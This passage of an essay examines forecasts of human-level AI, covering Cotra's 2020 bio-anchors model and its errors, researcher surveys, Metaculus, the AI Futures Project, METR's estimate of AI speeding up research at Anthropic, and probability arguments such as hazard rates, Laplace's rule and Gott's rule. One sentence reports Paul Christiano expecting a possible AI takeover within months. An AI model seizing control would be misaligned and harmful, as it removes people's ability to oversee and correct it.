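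That is a fair test, and Cotra does rather well on it. In both of the large surveys before her report, machine-learning researchers had put AI about forty years away. If she had unconsciously adjusted her model to agree with her profession, her forecast should have been nearer 2060.

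## What happened to the forecasts after 2020?

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast human-level AI in 32 years, close to the thirty that Platt's law predicts. By late 2026, most people who had made more than one forecast had moved the date much closer, and some expected machines to take over AI research within about a year.

### How Cotra reached 2052

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed this would require a machine about as intelligent as a person.

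Developers train a modern AI model by feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model. Moravec had asked when people could afford a computer that runs a mind, while Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train one. Scott Alexander went through her reasoning step by step in 2022.

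She began with an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that the brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ calculations a second. She settled on 10¹⁶ for a machine because she thought it would use its calculations less efficiently than a brain. At ten calculations per parameter, the machine would have 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

Cotra then used trends from earlier models to estimate how much computation the training would take. The answer depends on how long it takes to tell whether the machine did well. A gambler at a slot machine learns the result in a second, but the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra tried delays of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplied the computation by a thousand. She also made three estimates that avoid most or all of this reasoning.

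| Basis of the estimate | Calculations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network that waits minutes for feedback | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| The same, waiting hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| The same, waiting years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Everything one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Everything all animals' brains have computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

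The weights add up to 90%, and the estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ calculations, so 10³³ of them would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. Cotra expected three trends to make that computation affordable. Better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and the budget for the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Transformative AI would arrive once that budget covered the cost of training it. She gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

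Alexander tested how much Cotra's forecast depended on her choices. He changed the weights, cut the budget to a tenth, and made algorithms improve faster and hardware more slowly, but the median moved only to about 2065. This small shift made the forecast seem more robust than it was.

### The number she spent least time on

Alexander published a post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2026. He thought that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, but that Cotra had been right about most of what her critics attacked.

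He relied on a 2025 check by John Crox of a later version of the model. Tom Davidson had produced that version in 2023, and it moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by allowing for AI speeding up AI research. Crox compared the model's assumptions with measurements from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. The important quantity is effective computing power, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold.

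Most of the error came from algorithms. The forecasters had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Alexander gives 3.6 both as the forecasters' total annual growth factor and as the measured growth of computing power before algorithms are counted. If both figures are right, the forecasters expected computing power alone to grow about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3), so their estimates were too low by a factor of 1.3 for computing power and 2.3 for algorithms.

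These factors compound. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations, and Cotra's middle estimate was 10³³, ten powers of ten more. At 3.6-fold a year it takes 18 years to cover that distance, which leads to 2038, and at 10.7-fold it takes just under ten, which leads to 2030. (Cotra's own median was later than 2038 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, and partly because some of her estimates were much higher than 10³³.)

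Cotra had based her assumption about algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a machine nobody has built. Later research found that the measured speed varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements. Tripling efficiency every year means halving the computation needed every seven and a half months. The fastest halving time Alexander tried in his 2022 test was eighteen months, so the test didn't come close to the actual rate.

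Cotra had said in the report that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, another forecaster, complained that the model was too confident because she had given such quantities single values instead of ranges. Alexander agrees that ranges might have exposed the problem.

When Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's model, it predicted human-level AI in about 2030. Alexander is pleased that this "matches the current vibes", but agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence, since human-level AI hasn't arrived. The better argument for the model is that Crox used measured values rather than ones he liked. Someone who had known those values in 2020 would have predicted 2030 when most experts were saying 2060.

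Yudkowsky's predictions have also held up fairly well. He expected some new approach to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and Alexander sees no sign of one so far. But Yudkowsky also expected an earlier date than Cotra's, whether through existing methods or new ones, and by 2022 she had brought her date forward to 2040.

### Dates that moved towards the present

AI Impacts runs the largest repeated survey, which covers researchers who have published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which the researchers answered in December 2024 but AI Impacts published only in September 2026. The table lists these surveys alongside other repeated forecasts and one large panel.

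| Forecaster | When | What has to happen | Median date | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 | 32 |
| Cotra | 2022 | The same | 2040 | 18 |
| Machine-learning researchers | August 2022 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 38 |
| Machine-learning researchers | October 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| Machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | The same | 2042 | 18 |
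| Metaculus | February 2022 | General AI | 2052 | 30 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | General AI | About 2030 | 5 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | 6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top experts in non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 24 |
| Kokotajlo | About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Almost 4 |
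| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Just over 2 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Just over 2 |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | 2027 | About 1 |

The researchers' date neither stayed fixed nor receded. It came twenty years closer in 28 months, because the date itself moved eighteen years earlier. Thirteen of those years went between the first two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, but VentureBeat gives 2060.)

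Part of that first jump could be due to a change in who answered. AI Impacts had about 700 participants from two conferences in 2022 and 2,778 from six conferences and journals in 2023. The next survey drew on the same six sources, and the forecast date still moved five years earlier in fourteen months. About 10% of those invited replied, and the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

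The surveys also ask about "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for this was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, since a job is a collection of tasks, yet the researchers' date for jobs, 2098, is 56 years after their date for tasks, 2042. Portfolio reports that the organisers can't fully explain the gap, which is a reason not to take 2042 very literally. But both dates moved earlier, so the wording of the questions is unlikely to explain the direction of the change.

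Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, found the same direction in surveys, forecasting websites and models based on computing power. They caution that the way a question is put can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, and that forecasters have almost no settled cases from which to learn how accurate they are. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

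On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the expected wait for general AI had fallen to about five years in 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. By 26 July 2026, the forecast date on Metaculus was October 2032. The date had moved about two years later in roughly a year, so the expected wait had grown slightly. The size of this shift is uncertain because October 2032 is the date for the harder of two Metaculus questions, and Sarma and colleagues discuss the two together. The easier question stood at August 2028. Taken alone, the change between 2025 and 2026 would seem to fit Platt's law, though with a wait of five or six years instead of thirty.

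The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the latest date of the current forecasts in the table, apart from the question about occupations. This is partly because of its definition, which Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The machine has to outperform experts in the top tenth of their field, at no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median of 2050 also assumes that such AI will exist before 2100, which the typical panellist gave an 80% chance. Half of that 80% is roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median is later still. A single forecast from the panel can't show whether its date is moving.

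The fastest changes came from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder more than a year earlier than it had been three months before, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason was that new models had done better than they expected. Another was that Kokotajlo cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to manage from three years to one. He made this cut because one of the new models had impressed him, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it made the requirement for an automated coder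 easier to meet.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast just as quickly. In December 2025 he said human-level AI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was talking about 2030, and that autumn about 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also admitted that he had phrased some of his warnings to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously.

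Some people who expect AI soon are less definite. In *My AI Opinions*, also from 2026, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Because employers will take time to adopt it, he gives about even odds that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. So although his median date for a company having such AI is 2034, his figures suggest that life will change well after that.

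### How the forecasts have scored

People have graded forecasts of the steps towards human-level AI, although nobody can yet grade forecasts of human-level AI itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting political events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it too. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it, and not by much. What they said would happen in six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd had published an argument for AI by 2030 in March 2025, and he found that his own numbers were also too cautious.

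His results make it harder to dismiss forecasts of near-term transformative change as hype. But the test covered only 18 months, and a forecaster who is right about next year's models can still be wrong about how many more years transformative change will take.

The best-known forecast of this period is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025. It describes an intelligence explosion in 2027 step by step, with numbers that people can check as events unfold. By late 2026, progress was ahead of the scenario's schedule on some of these numbers and far behind on others.

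The scenario's forecast for the speed of AI research looks too cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, by an amount the scenario had forecast for five months later.

The scenario's forecast for task length looks much too bold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In the scenario, AI can complete tasks that would take a skilled person months by late 2026. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared this forecast with records of how AI performs at real work inside companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), and found it more than a hundred times too high.

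This comparison is partly unfair, as Naam acknowledges. The scenario used METR's scale, which measures tidy tasks by how long they would take a skilled programmer new to the problem. An expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which still leaves at least another factor of ten unexplained. Even on METR's scale, the scenario is behind schedule. Todd generously estimates that the best available models are at 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week.

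Other forecasters have avoided bad grades by leaving their predictions undefined. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions, and scored two of his ten for the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but it isn't clear what standard he will use to grade "AGI 2027".

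### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The recent changes in forecast dates depend heavily on whether AI helps people build better AI. If it does, the feedback loop Good described has begun, and extending the trends of the last few years would give a date that is too late.

From August to October 2026, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people and saw results from unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,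 METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.

The factor of two comes mainly from Anthropic's own index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, so Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors as well as accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic staff told METR that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents had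 answered informal polls without much thought, and because a company doesn't speed up twelvefold when its employees do some of their tasks faster.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. His reason may well be sincere, but the public has little evidence to test METR's judgement against.

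Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues found METR's estimates convincing enough to change their forecasts within a week. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If nobody deliberately slows down, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If these forecasts hold, Vinge's upper limit of 2030, which once seemed likely to pass unmet, will have been about right.

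Their reasoning has a weak point, which they partly admit. One of their new estimates, February 2027, comes from the same model they used in August, restricted to the runs in which the speed-up happens. But in August even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. If something so unlikely under the model has happened, the model may also be wrong about what comes next. Their simpler methods don't have this problem. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs, and their other simple methods give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028.

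Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had already become dissatisfied with relying on METR's time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, so they added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

Naam thinks that all benchmarks mislead forecasters, because their makers choose tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. OpenAI and Google have released figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies. He calculates from these that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for badly specified tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times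 higher for OpenAI.

The 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumes, AI at OpenAI would close it in about twenty months. Naam's more serious objection is that task length in real work isn't doubling that fast. At OpenAI it rose far more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. If that continues, forecasts that extend the benchmark trend are wrong about the growth rate as well as the starting point, though four months at one company is weak evidence of a trend.

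METR and Naam could both be right. An assistant that often fails at half-hour tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if its mistakes are quick to spot, and METR was told that AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than working alone. Replacing those researchers is harder because a machine would have to work for long periods with nobody checking it. Naam also reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the faster progress to more spending and other inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments, so its finding only partly addresses the economists' explanation.

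Even people who take METR's findings seriously disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and worries that some forecasters are treating a real possibility as the default. He reports that Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with her 2020 report, now expects very rapid progress soon and possibly an AI takeover within six to twelve months. The abstract of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more reserved, forecasting that AI will automate most AI research within a few years but leaving open whether an explosion follows.

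The latest report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence offers some support to both camps. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today, but most of that progress came from training on ever more data and computation, and this method is running into limits on both.

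### Claims that it has already begun

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, and a traveller who crosses a large one notices nothing unusual. The metaphor therefore suits a claim that the change has become unavoidable while daily life goes on much as before. It also makes the claim hard to refute, because Altman would predict no visible break. In the sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) treats Altman's view as a more qualified version of Vinge's, in which AI speeds up science and helps to create better AI.

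Executives had become more specific by autumn 2026. An anonymous newsletter, *2027*, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". It also reports that OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for the ability to improve AI. Executives know more than outsiders about their companies' work, but they also have a financial interest in impressing investors.

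Cotra, who now works at METR, has less to gain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Six years earlier, her model had given transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. Faster research isn't the same as transformative AI, but she might reasonably have expected this step to come much later.

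There are also results that few people would have expected from a machine so soon. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since shortened the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, it is strong evidence that AI can exceed people at some of their hardest intellectual work. However, mathematics is unusual because a computer can check every step, so Naam would expect AI to look most capable there.

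In early October, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when a machine would match a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought such a machine already existed, 24% expected one within two years and 19% expected one in three to five years. The median answer is therefore three to five years, although 52% also said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the target is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Still, the answers show that researchers disagreed about whether such a machine already existed as well as about when one would arrive.

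## Can a forecast stay thirty years away and still be reasonable?

It can, if the chance of the event is the same every year. Caesium-137, a radioactive metal, has a half-life of about thirty years, so an atom of it is as likely as not to decay within that time. If the atom is still intact after thirty years, the same is true of the next thirty, because its chance of decaying doesn't change with age. A physicist who gave the same intact atom even odds of decaying within thirty years, first in 1993 and again in 2023, would have been right both times.

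### The same chance every year

The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance that an event happens in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet. If h is small and constant, the chance of waiting more than t years is e^(−ht). The median wait is the value of t that makes this one half:

e^(−ht) = 1/2, so t = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h

For a median of thirty years, h must be 0.693/30, or about 2.3% a year. Now suppose s years go by and nothing happens. The chance of waiting more than t years longer is

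e^(−h(s+t)) / e^(−hs) = e^(−ht)

The s cancels, so the median wait is still thirty years. The predicted date moves one year later each year, as in Platt's law.

A median of thirty years allows a very wide range of outcomes. At this hazard rate, there is a 10% chance of the event coming within five years and a 10% chance of it taking about a century or more. A reader told only "thirty years" will probably imagine a much narrower range. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should be sure when AI will begin to transform the world, because there isn't enough evidence to determine the date.

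Suppose forecasters had said "thirty years" in 1960 and again in 1990, and both periods had passed without human-level AI. Even if they had been right each time that AI had a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years, this would have happened a quarter of the time (1/2 × 1/2). Someone who thought AI was impossible before 2020 would have been certain of this outcome, so the record favours him by at most four to one, which is some evidence against the forecasters but not much. At the same yearly rate, it would take about 130 years for the chance of AI not having arrived to fall below 5%. Many of the pioneers said twenty years, which is harder to excuse, because the same sixty years contain three such periods, and all three would pass without AI only one time in eight.

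"Always one year away" is a much more serious charge against a forecaster than "always thirty years away", because the failures add up much sooner. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Elon Musk for saying about seven years in a row that Tesla's cars were roughly a year from driving themselves. If that count is right and Musk meant only that success was as likely as not each time, the chance of seven failures in a row was 1 in 128.

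The comparison with an atom is weak in one respect, because an atom makes no progress towards decaying, while AI researchers presumably make some progress towards AI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish *grind*, which is mostly a matter of work and money, from *insight*, which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. Nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. A constant hazard rate is reasonable if AI depends on one missing idea that could occur to somebody in any year. But if AI depends on cheaper computers, as Moravec thought, the hazard rate should start low and rise, and a forecast that never came closer would be a mistake.

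### The probability of a fixed date

Someone who always forecasts "thirty years" has to keep changing his mind about any particular year. Take a forecaster who believes in a constant hazard rate with a thirty-year median, and ask him for the chance that AI arrives by 2030. For him the chance of waiting more than t years is 2^(−t/30). In 1993 there are 37 years to go, so his answer is

1 − 2^(−37/30) = 57.5%

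By 2023 there are two possibilities. If AI has arrived, his answer is 100%. If it hasn't, only seven years remain, and his answer is

1 − 2^(−7/30) = 14.9%

In 1993 he considers these outcomes equally likely, so the average of his future answers is

1/2 × 100% + 1/2 × 14.9% = 57.5%

which is where he started.

If you forecast reasonably, your present probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. Otherwise you already expect evidence that you haven't taken into account. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. Suppose the forecaster had planned in 1993 to keep saying 57.5% for 2030 as long as nothing happened. The average of his possible answers in 2023 would then have been about 79%, so he should have said 79% from the start.

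The rule does allow a forecast to move in a predictable direction. In any one year there is about a 98% chance that AI doesn't arrive and the forecaster's probability for 2030 falls, by one percentage point in the first year. The remaining 2% chance, that AI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%, offsets the small falls.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) discusses a story by Alan Hájek in which this looks like a paradox. The Cable Guy will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., and you think he is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. There is bound to be a time after 8 when he hasn't come yet and you think the afternoon is more likely. If every hour is equally likely and he hasn't come by 10 a.m., the chance of an afternoon visit will have risen to two-thirds. But at 8 this gives you no reason to bet on the afternoon. There is a one in four chance that he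 will have come by 10, so the chance of an afternoon visit is three-quarters of two-thirds, which is a half.

There is also a limit to how much you should expect your beliefs to change. Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra used, points out that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. Anyone who agreed with her should have thought it at most 20% likely that they would one day raise this to 50%. Anyone who has since raised it that far has either seen fairly surprising evidence or started too low.

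Carlsmith had expected language models to improve fast, but the models of 2023 still surprised him when he used them. He suspects that he had mistakenly accepted the trend in the abstract without believing it intuitively. He was writing mainly about the danger of AI rather than when it will arrive, but people who are surprised this way by each new model will also keep moving their forecasts closer.

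### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody has measured the hazard rate for human-level AI the way physicists have measured caesium's, so a forecaster should learn something about that rate from every year that passes without such AI.

AI research began in 1956 with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Suppose someone there thought AI was equally likely to be easy, with a median wait of 15 years, or hard, with a median wait of 150, and that in each case, AI had a constant chance of arriving each year. His overall median wait would have been 39 years. The chance of going thirty years without AI was 25% if it was easy and 87% if it was hard. By 1986, he should therefore have cut his probability that AI was easy from 50% to 22%, and his median remaining wait would have grown to more than 95 years.

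Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this is quite general. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last a long time more. Ord shows that it arises even when the hazard rate is constant or rising, provided that one is uncertain how large the rate is, although people often think it requires a rate that falls with age.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the classic formula for such cases, the *rule of succession*. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the daily chance never changes and that, before any observations, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. By the same reasoning, something that has failed to happen n times in a row has a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next try. The chance that it fails another m times is

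(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

This is one half when m is n + 1. After the 64 years without AI from 1956 to 2020, the median wait is therefore 65 years, and after another year without AI it is 66.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to AI and got a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2036. He explained that this was too high because the rule also implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. If each month counts as a try instead of each year, the chance in the first ten years rises to 99%.

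### Gott's rule and the dogs

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, reached nearly the same result as Laplace without assuming anything about hazard rates. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that the observer isn't at a special point in time. There is then a 50% chance that the thing observed is in the first half of its existence and will last at least as long again. There is also a 95% chance that it is in the middle 95% of its existence, so its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For seventy years of AI research without human-level AI, this gives a median of another seventy years and a 95% range from about 2028 to about 4750.

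The formula has done well in some tests. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that it was right for about 95% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his article came out. But the physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that such tests are trivial, because in any large group of things chosen without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. Once you know the age of one particular thing, your forecast should depend on how long things of that kind usually last.

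In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six oldest dogs owned by people in his department. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet against that at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. Gott objects that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, so the rule applies only to the group as a whole. This is a weak defence, because anyone who wants to know how long a dog or research programme will last usually knows its age already.

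Waiting for a baseball title is more like waiting for AI. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox hadn't won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. Caves calculates that a constant one-in-thirty chance each year would have given them 26%. By 2008 the Chicago Cubs had been waiting for about a century, so Gott's rule gave them only an even chance of winning within another century, but they won in 2016.

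Two wins don't prove much, but Caves had good reason to distrust the rule in these cases, because there are thirty teams, and players and managers come and go in far less than a century. He thinks Gott's rule is the best available guess only when you can't identify any relevant time scale. AI has several, such as how fast computing gets cheaper.

Gott also wouldn't use his formula at a wedding, because the guests have come specifically to see a marriage begin. AI forecasters may have the opposite problem if many of them ask shortly before AI arrives. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, commented that the number of people interested in the question is probably growing. If it grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks will ask during the last doubling time. By Gott's reasoning, a randomly chosen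 person who asks should then expect to wait about one doubling time, however long the field has existed, so the forecast would stay a constant distance away.

### How fast the distance should grow

Davidson kept Laplace's method but started from a much lower chance. Let the chance of success in the first year be 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v measures how firmly the forecaster holds his first estimate. If v is enormous, n/v is close to zero and the chance stays at 1/N for ever, as it does for the caesium atom. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, the median wait after n years of failure is N + n − 1, so it grows by one year per year whatever N is.

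Three forecasters who all begin with a median of thirty years can thus end up far apart:

| What the forecaster believes at the start | Median wait at the start | After 30 years without AI | After 60 years without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will come within 60 years, and each year is equally likely | 30 | 15 | The forecast has failed |
| The yearly chance is constant, and known to be 2.3% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
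| The yearly chance is constant but unknown (N = 31, v = 1) | 30 | 60 | 90 |

If the forecaster in the last row had started in 1956 and had since learned only that AI hadn't arrived, his forecast would have moved from 1986 to 2126.

Davidson's central value for N was 300, so he started out far more pessimistic. He chose it by comparing AI with other ambitious scientific projects and with inventions that transformed work, and he admits that these comparisons are weak. With N at 300, the 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The failures so far therefore can't justify thinking that AI is very unlikely to arrive soon. On Davidson's model, someone who thinks so must have expected, before anyone had tried to build AI, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

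This version gives a 4% chance of AI by 2036. Davidson got 8% when he counted growth in research effort instead of years, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. Both figures are higher because he expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly. Averaging over several versions, he settled on 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

On these figures, the chance of AI arriving this century is below 50%. A year earlier, Cotra had put the chance by 2100 at almost 80%, using evidence about computing power that Davidson deliberately left out. He considered this omission both a strength and a weakness, and offered his figure as a starting point that other evidence could change.

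If research effort keeps increasing, the distance can stop growing. Suppose that each year of one researcher's work counts as a try, and that the total amount of work ever done doubles every fifteen years. After a long run of failures, the median forecast is that success will take about as much work again as people have already done, which will always take another fifteen years. The wait is longer at first, while n is still small compared with N, and shrinks towards fifteen years. A constant distance can therefore be reasonable even if the only new information is that more people are working on the problem. However, this result depends on what counts as a try. Davidson mostly counted percentage increases in effort, and steady exponential growth produces the same number of those every year, so the distance grows again.

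Without such growth in effort, a forecaster who isn't sure of the rate needs evidence of progress just to keep the forecast thirty years away. In the last row of the table, someone whose median is still thirty years away after sixty years of failure must have seen enough progress to cut it from ninety. To bring it down to five, as some forecasters have, he would need to have seen much more. Progress he was already certain of doesn't count, because his forecast included it from the start.

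Such evidence, when it exists, can easily outweigh the passage of time. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala took the age of the Riemann Hypothesis as a hint that nobody was about to solve it. The problem was 153 years old, so Gott's rule would have put the chance of a proof within 14 years at about 8%. If the 2026 proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge holds up, machines' progress in mathematics was a much better guide than the age of the problem.

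### Less flattering explanations

Forecasters may also keep the distance constant for reasons unrelated to hazard rates. One is the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even though they know that similar projects ran late. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published a study in which students predicted when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days but took 56. In related experiments, people remembered missing earlier deadlines but blamed unusual circumstances. Someone who blames unusual circumstances every time could believe for decades that the end is equally far off.

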